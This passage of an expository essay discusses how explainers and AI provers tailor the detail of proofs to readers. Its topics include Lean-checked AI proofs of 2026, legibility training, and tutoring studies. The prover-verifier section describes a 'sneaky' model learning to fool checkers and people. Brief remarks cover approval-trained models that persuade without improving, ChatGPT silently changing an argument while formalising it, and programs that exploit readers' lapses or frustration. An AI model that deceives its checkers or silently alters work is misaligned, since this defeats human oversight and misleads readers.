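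P.rex also needs a proof that contains more than one justification for the same line, from high-level lemmas down to natural deduction. It assumes that every user can follow natural deduction. For each line, it picks the most abstract justification that the user knows. In Fiedler's example, the proof has established that a is in U or in V. P.rex concludes that a is in U ∪ V and cites a lemma about unions. The user asks, "Why does this follow?" P.rex then lowers the activation of the lemma, deletes the conclusion from its list of what the user knows, and tries to explain the line again with a more detailed justification that has two cases. If a is in U, it is in U ∪ V by the definition of union, and the same is true if a is in V.

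Like the Lisp adviser that answered "Huh?", P.rex recovers without finding out what confused the user. The line relied on one lemma, so P.rex had an obvious assumption to revise. In *Dialog-Driven Adaptation of Explanations of Proofs*, Fiedler describes a version of P.rex that lets users interrupt at any point and uses these exchanges to revise its model of them. The reader's questions could correct a list of mastered concepts in the same way. The theory of memory adds an estimate, made before she asks, of what she has forgotten. In 1998 P.rex was still a design, and Fiedler had not yet compared its explanations with those of an earlier program that used a fixed level of detail.

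P.rex's activations come closer to representing what a reader has in mind at a given moment than any of Schiller and Benzmüller's features. But P.rex calculates them from assumptions about what she knew at the start, a log of what it has presented to her, and equations that are the same for every reader. Its only evidence about her in particular comes from her earlier sessions and her interruptions, and it records nothing about her emotions. Even so, a deceptive program could use the same estimate that P.rex uses to decide when to repeat a lemma to predict when she would miss a false version of it.

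## Machine-written proofs that are correct and hard to read

P.rex and the tutoring software handled proofs about a page long. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved some of the most famous open statements in mathematics. These proofs are a harder test of whether correct notation makes an adequate explanation. Computers checked every step of the largest one, but the mathematician who released it could not fully explain how it worked.

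### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. According to The Indian Express, Leonardo de Moura developed it at Microsoft Research in 2013, and mathematicians later built a shared library of definitions and theorems for it, called Mathlib. If U is a subset of V and a belongs to U, then a belongs to V. In Lean, that step takes one line:

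`example (h : U ⊆ V) (ha : a ∈ U) : a ∈ V := h ha`

The line names the two assumptions `h` and `ha` and states the conclusion. The proof, after `:=`, applies `h` to `ha`.

Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* explains that Lean works in two stages. A large program translates what the author wrote, including shortcuts that automate routine arguments, into a minimal logical language. A small program called the kernel then checks the translation step by step. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. The kernel can't lose track of an argument as a human reader can, so it accepts a proof that buries its main idea as readily as one that opens with it.

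Lean can't establish that the formal statement is the one mathematicians care about. This was easy to confirm for the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib already contained a one-line definition, but it is harder for other results. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) examined the Lean code for ten proofs that OpenAI released in August and found that a person needs to read only 0.263% of it to confirm what it proves. One of the ten concerns a conjecture of the mathematician Alain Connes. The 223 relevant lines are quick to read, but only a specialist in his field who is also fluent in Lean can decide whether they express what Connes conjectured.

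### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's AI model, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code and no conventional paper. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that the code was about seven times the size of Mathlib and that only one of its 175,188 files contained comments. The final argument takes up 6.6% of the code, and the rest builds the tools it needs.

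Mathematicians can use the theorem at once, since the same code proves a general version of the hypothesis on which large parts of number theory depend, but they can't yet use the method. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge admitted he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes Fields medalist Terence Tao as saying that mathematicians had learned almost nothing from the proof.

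The mathematician Daniel Litt distinguishes a proof that is badly explained from one that is too long to read in a lifetime. Better writing can fix only the first problem. The Riemann proof at first looked like a clear case of the second. But a few days later Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, released two much shorter versions he had produced with colleagues and Claude. The table shows how long each would take to read at one line a minute for 2,000 hours a year.

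| Version | Lines of code | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.4 million | 145 years |
| Readable rewrite | About 300,000 | 2.5 years |
| Compact rewrite | About 76,000 | 8 months |

Most of the original's length came from how Claude wrote the proof rather than from the theorem itself. Before Sernau's rewrite, volunteers used automatic tools to delete code that the final theorem didn't depend on, but they could remove at most about 8%, and their trimmed version never compiled. Sernau instead expanded the definitions to get one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications that cut across the old files, and repackaged the result. In some places he needed a completely different argument.

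The readable rewrite has about four times as much code as the compact one, plus documentation and a navigation guide. Whoever prepared it evidently thought that readers need more than the shortest correct text. That is still a guess, because no mathematician had read the whole proof when Sernau released the two versions.

### A paper that the checked proof does not support

In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time, and published both a paper and a Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the two arguments differ, so readers can't rely on the Lean proof to confirm the argument they follow in the paper.

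They introduce the problem with a school-level claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. At x = 0 this factorisation gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted it, which established the theorem but not the user's argument.

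The Navier–Stokes discrepancies are subtler. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function in terms of m + 4 derivatives of the function it is computed from. The closest theorem in the Lean code relies on a different infinite series and so needs m + 5, which makes it weaker than the paper's lemma. The Lean code's bound on the effect of pressure also contains a quantity that the paper's bound doesn't, and its proof takes a different route.

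Bastounis and colleagues do not claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The theorem is therefore secure, but anyone building on the paper's lemmas has to check them in the ordinary way.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can guarantee a faithful translation from ordinary mathematical language into Lean, because resolving the ambiguities is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop). This doesn't rule out a faithful translation of a particular paper, especially if its writer takes care to avoid ambiguity.

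Many papers have no Lean proof. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error in one. The Indian Express reports that 300 of the remaining 719 had Lean proofs of their main results. Someone checking the other 419 has to be able to follow the text.

### Experts as readers

Henry Yuen was close to an ideal reader for one of OpenAI's August papers, which proves a theorem about quantum games that he had worked on for years and starts where his own 2016 paper left off. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) presumed that the proof was correct but complained that the paper spends pages on routine setup and then introduces the crucial construction in Section 4 as if it were obvious. He wrote that a paper arranged like that would normally make him suspect that its authors had something to hide.

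In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Najib Idrissi (2026) describes the same fault in his own use of language models, complaining that they explain the easy parts at length and mention the main idea only in passing. These are two people's impressions, but both complaints are about proportion rather than length. Some steps in the texts are too small and others too large, so making every step smaller or larger would not fix them.

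The proofs may be hard to read because the systems have no model of their readers. A writer who knew what specialists in quantum information already understand would shorten the setup and explain the new construction. A class-level reader model is enough for this, because almost any such specialist would want the same changes. Yuen also spent about an hour asking ChatGPT about the proof, and found that its answers mixed the vocabularies of physicists, operator algebraists and quantum information theorists. This also looks like a failure to write for one kind of reader.

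ChatGPT may still have had the knowledge and used it poorly. The experiments that made language models' answers more or less expert by altering the models' internal activity suggest that models have rough representations of their users.

Yuen's hour of questions is also a problem for the view that conversation can correct an explainer's rough picture of the reader. He knew what he was missing and said so, but still didn't get it. However, he wanted more than a clearer account of the steps. He wanted to know what wider theory would have made this approach the obvious one to try, and what else the technique could prove. The answers may not be known yet. An explainer with a perfect model of Yuen would have known that he wanted them, but would still have needed the mathematics to answer him.

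### Lemmas that do no work

The evidence suggests that AI systems' proofs are hard to read for some reason other than neglect of proof-writing conventions. Mathematicians usually divide a long proof into lemmas, name the important ones and reuse them. If the systems simply failed to do this, their proofs would contain long stretches without intermediate results.

Anthropic reports that the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude wrote in the summer contains 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas, roughly 18 for each theorem. The lemmas are local to particular files, and the code is not yet ready to be added to Mathlib.

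Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured how intermediate claims affect the size of proofs. He compiled 96 projects from OpenAI's library against the same version of Mathlib and compared their proofs with Mathlib's, in the form that Lean checks. 40% of OpenAI's proofs were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% of Mathlib's. A lemma normally saves space because a writer proves it once and uses it several times. If the proof uses it only once, stating it separately can make the whole proof longer.

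Aryal also measured how much of the possible saving in length each proof achieves. A proof that takes 1,000 symbols with everything written out might take 400 if each repeated piece appears once and the writer refers back to it, a possible saving of 600. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of the possible saving, which would shorten this example to 814 symbols, and Mathlib's achieved 73%, which would shorten it to 562. Some of the gap comes from Lean's automation, which produces long stretches of logic that nobody wrote by hand. Among proofs that use no automation, the figures are 55% for OpenAI and 86% for Mathlib.

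Mathlib is a demanding standard for this comparison because its contributors write for reuse and an automatic tool already checks their code for useless steps. *LeanPolish* (2026) presents a program that shortens Lean proofs. The program removed 19.7% and 6.1% of the text from two sets of proofs by the AI system Goedel-Prover-V2, but almost nothing from a sample of Mathlib. The difference shows the effect of Mathlib's editing, so a fair test of whether machines write worse than people would compare first drafts with first drafts. The program also removed much less from the proofs of two other AI provers, 2.7% and 1.2% on the same eight problems, so wastefulness varies considerably between systems.

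Machine-written proofs may be wasteful because they are unfinished drafts, but that doesn't fully explain their style. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared AI and human proofs of the propositions in Euclid's *Elements* by looking at which earlier results each proof cites. The citations in different AI runs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to those in the human proofs. The pattern held across models, and the gap was more likely to appear for propositions with more complex proofs. AI systems thus seem to follow their own conventions, which human readers haven't had to learn.

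Shortness is an appealing measure of readability because a program can compute it without any information about people. The computer scientist Stan Letovsky makes a careful case for this measure in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026). He suggests judging a proof's size relative to a shared library, so that a concept already in the library adds nothing to the size. *Compression is all you need* (2026) draws a related distinction between the length of a Mathlib entry as written and its length once every definition inside it has been expanded. For example, a line that mentions a "group" is short only because the definition of a group is somewhere else.

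A reader who doesn't know the definition has to learn it, so measuring size relative to Mathlib assumes a reader who knows Mathlib. The developers of the human-style prover made the same kind of assumption when they decided which facts its library should contain. Making a proof shorter also doesn't ensure that it emphasizes the important steps. Half the setup could be cut from the proof that Yuen read, and it could still introduce the main construction without comment.

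### Asking for a better write-up

Perhaps the systems could have written readable proofs but nobody asked them to. Yuen wished that OpenAI had spent "a couple more prompts" on the text. According to a comment quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mastodon, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version of OpenAI's work on the unique games conjecture, a statement about how hard it is to find approximate answers to certain problems. The commenter, who said that Fortnow got one, asked why OpenAI had not done so itself.

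If asking for a "better written" proof was enough, Claude must already have known a good deal about what mathematicians want from a proof. Fortnow did not have to explain that the main idea should come early, or which steps a theorist would find routine. This suggests that the original was hard to read because an instruction or incentive to use such knowledge was missing, rather than the knowledge.

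Sernau's readable version of the Riemann proof supports the same conclusion. Claude wrote all of its code and documentation, while people supplied direction and suggestions. Claude had also helped produce the original 17 million lines, which had almost no comments. OpenAI's Lean code on Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, came out without the 1,147-page explanation. Within hours, other people had AI agents deriving explanatory documents from the code, according to *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post critical of OpenAI.

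Alpöge, however, had considered a write-up of the Riemann proof and decided against it. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes him as saying he did not want a "slop writeup" attached to the problem and didn't think he could produce anything readable. He also said the 250,000-page draft he had mentioned was a joke, so it is not evidence of what Claude could do when asked.

Nobody has reported testing the rewritten proofs on readers. A mathematician who calls a version better written may mean that it looks more like a paper. The 2013 blog polls had the same weakness. The Navier–Stokes case raises another risk, that a system asked to improve an argument may change it without saying so. People can also do the rewriting. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* describes how five mathematicians digested one AI result, checked it and related it to the existing literature within a day.

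A simple request like "make this more readable" can work with Claude, which learned to write from an enormous amount of human text, including mathematicians' advice and complaints about writing. The same request might fail with a system whose developers had filtered all of that out to keep it ignorant of people, because the system might have no idea what would count as an improvement.

### Rewarding proofs that a weaker checker can follow

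Developers could make readability part of training instead of asking for it afterwards. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Yining Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on grade-school mathematics problems. They wanted solutions to be legible, by which they meant clear and easy to check. Their method repeats three steps:

1. A small model learns to judge whether a written solution is correct.
2. A larger model writes solutions in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the small model accepts. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that the small model accepts.
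3. The small model trains again on the new solutions, including those that fooled it.

The researchers had found that rewarding only correct answers made solutions harder to check. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging heavily optimised solutions as when judging less optimised ones. With the new method, people became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions as training went on, although no person had rated them during training. But the larger model trained this way solved fewer problems than one trained only to get the right answer.

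This suggests how the proofs of 2026 might have become so hard to read. If a developer rewards a system whenever Lean accepts its proof, the reward gives no advantage to proofs that leave out useless lemmas or put the main idea first. Lean's kernel is a very simple program, but it can check a proof however long or disorganized it is. The small model is a better substitute for a human reader because it can fail to follow a confusing proof.

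A small language model is still only a rough substitute for a human reader. Like a student, it may fail to follow a step that skips too much, but it won't get bored by ten pages of setup or forget a lemma after a break. Because its training text came from people, it may have trouble in similar places, whereas a checker trained only on formal proofs might have trouble elsewhere. The experiment also used short problems with known answers, which are very different from research papers.

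Later work examined other ways of involving human readers. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported later in 2024 that training on human approval made language models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators with limited time accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems. In 2025 Scott Emmons, Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model grade whether a person could follow another model's reasoning. Their grader has to predict what a human reader would understand, whereas Kirchner and colleagues' checker only has to try to follow the solution.

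The larger model in the 2024 experiment learns which solutions the small model will accept. This is effectively a model of a type of reader, although nobody designed it as one and the reader is a machine. What the larger model learned also carried over to people, who became worse at judging the sneaky solutions as training went on. Without any feedback from a person, it had learned to exploit weaknesses that people share with the checker. Kumar and Garrabrant hoped that a system without human models would be unable to make bad work look good, but this result suggests that training against another machine could be enough to teach it how.

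A weak checker might still help with the mismatch that Bastounis and colleagues found. ChatGPT was capable enough to repair the faulty factorisation while translating it, so the error disappeared without being reported. A developer could instead give the write-up to a model that can turn small, explicit steps into Lean but can't solve the problem itself. That model would probably fail at (x − 1)(x + 1)², and the writer would have to correct the line that people read.

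## Choosing the level of detail for a particular person

Testing a proof on a weaker model can reveal steps that are too big for it to follow. But human readers also have time pressures and bad past experiences that the model lacks. The right amount of detail for a person could depend on what she wants the result for, what she already knows, what she is paying attention to and how she feels. Researchers have studied what happens when an explainer learns each of these things. In many of these cases, the explainer could have done without a model of the individual reader, because she had stated her purpose, belonged to a familiar type of reader or could have chosen a setting herself.

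### Telling a stranger the time

Someone whose watch shows 3:08 will often tell a stranger that it is ten past three. *Truthfulness and Relevance in Telling The Time* (Van der Henst, Carles and Sperber, 2002) used this habit to test whether people fit the precision of an answer to the person asking. Experimenters asked people in public places in France for the time. Even if nobody rounded, about 20% of replies would be multiples of five minutes, so if p per cent of replies were multiples of five, the estimated share of people who rounded is (p − 20) / 80.

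| Who answered | Share who rounded |
|---|---|
| Paris science students with analogue watches | 97% |
| Paris science students with digital watches | 57% |
| Shoppers in Lille, after a plain request | 94% |
| Shoppers in Lille, when the asker held up a watch and said it was going wrong | 49% |
| Walkers in a Paris park, 16 to 30 minutes before an appointment the asker mentioned | 97% |
| Walkers in the same park, 14 minutes or less before the appointment | 75% |

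Reading the exact time off a digital watch is easier than rounding it, yet more than half of the students with digital watches rounded. Van der Henst and colleagues conclude that people make this effort to give the listener a simpler answer. Custom could also explain the rounding. If people usually tell one another the time in five-minute steps, a student might round without thinking about who asked.

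Custom alone can't explain the other two experiments. In Lille the answers changed with the wording of the request, and in the park, where everyone heard the same request, they changed with how soon the appointment was. The man with the faulty watch had practically stated his purpose, since anyone who knows how to set a watch knows it takes an exact time. The asker with the appointment revealed less about their purpose, and Van der Henst and colleagues take the drop from 97% to 75% as evidence that some speakers attend to a stranger's unexpressed concerns.

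A simple calculation would produce the same adjustment. For someone with an appointment at 3:30, rounding 3:08 to 3:10 turns 22 remaining minutes into 20, an error of 9%, while rounding 3:28 to 3:30 turns two remaining minutes into none. A program given the appointment time could keep this error below 10% without representing anybody's worries, although its designer would have to know that people with appointments care about how much time they have left. Most of the walkers rounded anyway, even though they could presumably imagine being late.

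The same reasoning applies to the beam. An inspector comparing a sag of 8.7 mm with a limit of 11 mm needs no more digits. If a machine under the floor could tolerate only 8.7 mm, the calculator's 8.73 would be over the limit, and the explainer should note on the sheet that inputs accurate to two figures can't show whether the sag is within it. The explainer needs to know the limit and that the reader will compare the sag with it, and can learn both from the inspector or the building code.

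### Naming landmarks in New York

People can often quickly discover the relevant part of what someone else knows, even though that knowledge is hard to state in a sentence. In *References in Conversation Between Experts and Novices* (1987), Ellen Isaacs and Herbert Clark asked pairs of people, some of whom knew New York and some of whom did not, to put pictures of the city's landmarks in order by talking about them. Partners worked out each other's level of knowledge almost immediately and adjusted the names and descriptions they used. Someone who knew the city could use a building's name with another expert, but would describe the building's appearance to a novice. The experts also taught the novices names as they went along, which made later references shorter.

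Feedback matters a great deal when choosing how much detail to give someone. *Changing Ideas about Reference* (Clark and Bangerter, 2004) describes experiments from the 1960s in which people referred repeatedly to the same odd drawings. With a partner who responded, the average description shrank from ten words to two. People who spoke into a tape recorder for a future listener did not shorten their descriptions. In *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992), one pair shortened its description of a figure from 54 words to four. The speakers could be brief because they knew which descriptions had already worked, and a program could get that information from a transcript.

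A writer has no such transcript, but can give a name and a description together, as in "the Citicorp Building, the tall one with the sloping roof". *What's in a Name?* (Gegg-Harrison and Tanenhaus, 2016) reviews several experiments on when people do this. In one series, speakers learned invented names for invented creatures, then talked about them with a partner who knew only some of the names. Speakers who had learned the shared names together with that partner were good at avoiding using a name the partner didn't know by itself. Speakers who had learned alone, and had only heard which names the partner knew, did this less well but still adapted.

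One group had learned the names with somebody else and then heard that a new partner knew the same ones. These speakers avoided unexplained names nearly as well as those who had learned with their actual partner, but they added descriptions much more often, even to names the partner knew. They treated the new partner as the same type of person as the old one and added descriptions in case the partner didn't know a name. A writer with only a class-level model of the reader can do the same. In the landmark task, an explainer could have learned most of what they needed by asking "Do you know New York?", and giving both the name and the description would have worked without asking.

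### When extra detail does harm

A description of a building takes a few words, but a derivation of the 48 in the beam formula may take half a page. Including everything for everyone takes up a little of experts' time, and research on the expertise reversal effect suggests that it can also make them learn less. According to the Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*, strong support keeps beginners from overloading their working memory but can hinder people who know the subject.

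Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* reports a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, which combined 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Beginners learned more with strong support than with weak support, by 0.505 standard deviations, while people with more prior knowledge learned more with weak support, by 0.428 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average beginner with strong support would do better than about 69% of beginners with weak support, and the average expert with strong support would do worse than about 67% of experts with weak support.

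These figures give a rough idea of how much it helps to know one fact about a reader. Suppose half the readers of a text are beginners and half are experts, and scores vary equally in both groups. Giving everyone strong support instead of weak support would raise the average score by only about 0.04 standard deviations, because the gain for beginners and the loss for experts nearly cancel. Giving beginners strong support and experts weak support would raise the average by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with strong support for everyone, and by about 0.25 compared with weak support for everyone.

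That gain comes from knowing only whether a reader is a beginner or an expert, which she could usually tell the explainer. But real readers fall between these extremes, and Learning and the Brain points out that no exact line separates low prior knowledge from high. The effect also varied by subject and age, and was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities.

In these studies, "support" includes worked examples and guidance during practice as well as the number of steps on a page, and the measure is how much people learn. An engineer checking a beam may not care about learning. She can also skip an appendix, while a student in an experiment may have to work through the material as presented. The meta-analysis is therefore a good reason to separate optional detail from the main argument, but a weaker reason to profile every reader.

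### Asking a language model for a level

If most of the benefit comes from knowing the reader's general level, a user could type that level into a prompt. In *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works. They compiled about 13,400 "why" questions, such as why leaves change colour in autumn, and had language models answer each one for adults with an elementary-school, high-school or graduate education.

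Three people read each of GPT-4's answers to 400 of the questions and guessed which level it was written for. The majority guess matched the intended level about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Most answers seemed to be for high-school readers. The researchers also collected texts from the web for 40 questions, taking simple ones from a Reddit forum, intermediate ones from blogs and similar pages, and advanced ones from academic papers. People identified the level of these texts 79% of the time.

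That comparison may make the web texts look better than they are, because people can recognize a passage from a journal even if they can't tell whether it would help a physicist. But the result also shows how much a writer can borrow from existing genres. People already write different kinds of text for beginners and for researchers, and the collectors only had to find them.

GPT-4's answers became longer and used rarer words as the level rose. On a standard readability scale, where lower scores mean harder text, the three levels averaged 54, 46 and 35, but scores varied so much within each level that the groups overlapped heavily. Joshi and colleagues found similar overlap in three smaller models.

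In a second study, adults at each educational level judged whether an answer introduced a concept new to them and connected it to something they knew. An answer counted as informative only if it did both. The researchers used GPT-4 answers that people in the first study had placed at the intended level, which should have given the model an advantage. Even so, physics graduates got an informative answer written for their level on only 19% of the questions. Averaged across the groups, the web texts were about 20% more informative than GPT-4's answers.

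The version of GPT-4 in these studies dates from June 2023, and current models are much more capable, so the 50% figure is weak evidence about them. The experiments by Fuentes and Mueller described earlier found that newer models write at a higher reading level when researchers push their internal activity towards expertise. But writing at a higher reading level doesn't necessarily tell a physicist something she doesn't know. Even a better model would face a problem built into the request, because a graduate degree in physics is good evidence of whether someone understands the scattering of light, but very little evidence of whether she knows why countries have flags.

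If a participant said that an answer contained nothing new, the researchers showed her the next level up, and if it didn't connect with what she knew, they showed her the next level down. Two buttons marked "simpler" and "more advanced" would let readers make the same adjustments themselves, without any record of their education. The buttons would help only readers who can tell that an answer doesn't suit them.

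### Telling the explainer what one person knows

The best evidence for giving an explainer facts about an individual comes from the University of Freiburg. In *Can Experts Benefit from Information about a Layperson’s Knowledge*, Wittwer, Nückles and Renkl (2004) paired 60 computer science students with 60 students of psychology and the humanities. The psychology and humanities students sent their partners six prepared questions through a text interface and could write back as often as they liked. One question was about why a printer printed only one part of a web page that had several.

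A third of the experts saw a small panel that rated their partner on five-point scales for general computer knowledge, internet knowledge, and knowledge of each of two technical terms relevant to the question. The ratings came from tests the partner had taken beforehand. Another third saw no panel, and the rest unknowingly saw a panel with somebody else's ratings.

| | True ratings | No ratings | Somebody else's ratings |
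|---|---|---|---|
| Score before, out of 3 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Score after | 1.97 | 1.66 | 1.37 |
| Average gain | 1.52 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Questions sent back to the expert | 2.15 | 4.35 | 4.70 |

People learned most, and asked half as many questions, when their expert had true information about them. The panel didn't help in the third group, so its benefit can't have come merely from reminding experts that they were writing for a layperson. However, the group with true ratings happened to start 0.22 points lower than the group without any ratings, which accounts for about two-fifths of the difference in their gains.

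This is some evidence against the view that a rough picture and some questions are enough. The people whose experts had no ratings asked twice as many questions and still scored lower. They may not have known what to ask, or may have settled for an answer they only half understood. But the successful explainers had very little information, since four ratings on a five-point scale allow only 625 combinations, or at most 9.3 bits. The panel counts as an individual reader model because it describes what one person knows, but anyone can read it at a glance, and it contains nothing about that person's attention or feelings.

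The person could also have filled in the panel herself, much like a user setting. In an earlier experiment by Nückles and Stürz, laypeople's ratings of their own knowledge also increased what they learned and halved the number of questions they asked. Wittwer and colleagues switched to test scores because self-ratings are less accurate, but nobody compared the two in the same experiment.

In *How to Make Instructional Explanations in Human Tutoring More Effective*, Nückles, Wittwer and Renkl (2006) tried a similar panel with 30 tutor-student pairs in clinical psychology. The tutors explained theories of depression and phobias to first-year students, and half of the tutors saw ratings of what their student knew. Both groups of students improved by similar amounts on multiple-choice questions about the concepts. But students whose tutors had seen the ratings were better at applying a theory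 to a new case, such as explaining how a woman called Elke came to fear flying, and they expressed fewer false beliefs.

The panel gave only low, moderate or high ratings and did not mention misconceptions, so explanations that suit what a student knows can apparently prevent some errors the tutor hasn't noticed. The result also matters for judging whether an explanation is adequate. Both groups could recognise the right definition, but one could use it better, so a test of recall would have shown no benefit from knowing the reader.

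Wittwer, Nückles and Renkl (2008) found that experts who underestimated a learner's knowledge harmed learning as much as those who overestimated it. This fits the expertise reversal effect, and it counts against assuming that a reader knows little and always choosing the longer version when in doubt.

### Updating the estimate as a student works

A panel of ratings goes out of date as a student learns. Tutoring programs can revise their estimates after every answer, and a common method, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson published in 1995, needs only four numbers for each skill:

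- p, the probability that the student already has the skill
- s, the probability of a slip, when she has the skill but answers wrongly
- g, the probability of a lucky guess
- t, the probability that she acquires the skill while working on a problem

After a correct answer, the program replaces p with p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g]. It then adds t times one minus the result, in case she has just learned the skill. If p is 0.4, s is 0.1, g is 0.2 and t is 0.1, one correct answer raises the estimate to 0.78, a second to 0.95 and a third to 0.99. A wrong third answer would instead lower it to 0.72. The program can stop showing her the full working once the estimate passes a threshold.

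Ron Salden, Vincent Aleven and colleagues tested this kind of decision in a geometry tutor and reported the results in 2010. One version of the tutor replaced worked examples with problems on a fixed schedule for all students. Another replaced them when it estimated that the individual student understood the principle. A third had no worked examples. In one laboratory and one classroom experiment, the researchers found evidence that students learned more with the individual schedule than with the fixed one.

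This comparison is the most direct evidence here for modelling each student rather than the class, since both versions had the same content and differed in when each student saw it. A setting that students controlled themselves might not have worked as well. In an earlier study of a geometry tutor, Aleven and Kenneth Koedinger found that students often didn't ask for help when they needed it, and that many clicked through the hints to reach the answer.

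Results from whole courses are harder to interpret. In a trial in 147 American schools, an algebra course that included such a tutor had no clear effect in its first year, but raised high-school students' scores by about 0.2 standard deviations in its second. The course also came with its own textbook and teaching methods, so the trial doesn't show how much the estimates contributed.

Language models make it easy to give a tutor class-level knowledge instead. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a tutoring version or no AI. The tutoring version's prompt included an instruction not to give away the answer and, for each problem, the solution, common mistakes and teachers' advice on what hints to give. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised students' grades by 48% and the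 tutor by 127%. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the tutor did about as well as that group.

The list of common mistakes may have helped, but withholding the answer could account for the whole difference. Whether to leave out a step depends on the reader's purpose. A student who wants to learn benefits from finding the step herself, but a missing line doesn't help an inspector check a beam. The user can say whether she wants to learn or to check.

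### Noticing that attention has drifted

A reader may know everything she needs and still miss the line about the supports because she is looking elsewhere. In 2012, Sidney D'Mello and colleagues built a biology tutor that used an eye tracker to detect when students looked away from the important parts of the screen. An animated character then told them to pay attention. Each of 48 students learned some topics with this tutor and others with an ordinary version.

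The reminders got students to look back at the screen. Students also did better on questions that required deep reasoning, although their motivation and general engagement hardly changed. The overall benefit depended on the student's academic ability. The experiment did not compare reminders triggered by the eye tracker with reminders at fixed intervals, so it doesn't establish that the tutor had to detect when a student's attention had wandered.

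Attention shifts too quickly for a user to record it in a setting, but many documents follow genre norms that help inattentive readers. News reports give the main facts first because readers may stop at any point, and many technical reports open with a summary for the same reason. A sheet that begins "Passes: 8.7 mm against a limit of 11 mm" would work for the inspector who reads on her phone between site visits, whether or not the writer knew about the phone. A web page can also adapt its layout to the width of her screen. Neither method can show that she has read the line about the supports without taking it in, but a question about the supports could.

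### Tutors that respond to boredom and confusion

D'Mello, Art Graesser and colleagues developed an experimental version of AutoTutor, a program that teaches by conversation. It monitored students' replies, posture and faces for signs of boredom, confusion and frustration. When it detected one of these, it responded with encouragement and changed its animated face and voice to match. In 2010 they reported an experiment in which 84 students learned about computers in two sessions.

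The encouraging version helped students who knew little about the subject, but only in the second session. Students who knew more never benefited from it. Perhaps the knowledgeable students wanted to get on with the material, while the beginners needed encouragement only after they had struggled for a while.

If so, a class-level rule of encouraging beginners from the second session on and leaving everyone else alone might have been enough. Testing this would require a version of the tutor that gave the same remarks on a schedule, without reading anyone's face. The experiment also varied the tone of the tutor's replies more than the amount of explanation, so it is only indirect evidence about level of detail. A manipulative program that could recognise when a student is frustrated could also use this to choose the moment when she would accept almost anything.

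An explainer that recognises an emotion still has to decide how to respond to it. In a set of experiments that D'Mello and colleagues published in 2014, confusion sometimes helped students learn, so adding detail to clear it up isn't always the best response. Two animated characters contradicted each other about the quality of a scientific study, and the student had to decide who was right. Students who became confused by a contradiction did better on later tests than students who had seen the characters agree. An explainer that cleared up every confusion immediately would have removed their reason to think. Again, this applies to somebody who wants to learn, whereas an inspector with a deadline would prefer to have the contradiction resolved.

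### Protocols for bad news

When a doctor tells a patient that she has cancer, the patient's feelings clearly affect how much detail she can use. In 1983, Suzanne Miller and Charles Mangan studied 40 women in a less serious situation, before a cervical examination. They used a questionnaire to sort the women into those who usually seek information about a threat and those who usually avoid it. Half of each group received a lot of information about the procedure, and the other half received the usual small amount. The women showed less physical arousal when the amount suited their style.

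Here the right level of detail did depend on a fact about the individual that neither the purpose nor the diagnosis would have revealed. The researchers learned it from a questionnaire rather than from watching faces, and a clinic could similarly ask each patient how much she wants to know.

A default level of detail would suit most people. Valerie Jenkins and colleagues reported in 2001 that 87% of the 2,331 cancer patients in a British survey wanted all possible information, good or bad. A doctor who always told patients everything would go against the wishes of about one in eight. She can't reliably identify those patients by age or diagnosis, so she has to ask.

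That question is one of the six steps in SPIKES, a protocol that Walter Baile, Robert Buckman and colleagues published in 2000. Each letter stands for a step, in order.

| Step | What the doctor does | What she still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Finds a private room, sits down and makes sure nobody will interrupt | Whether a relative's presence will help |
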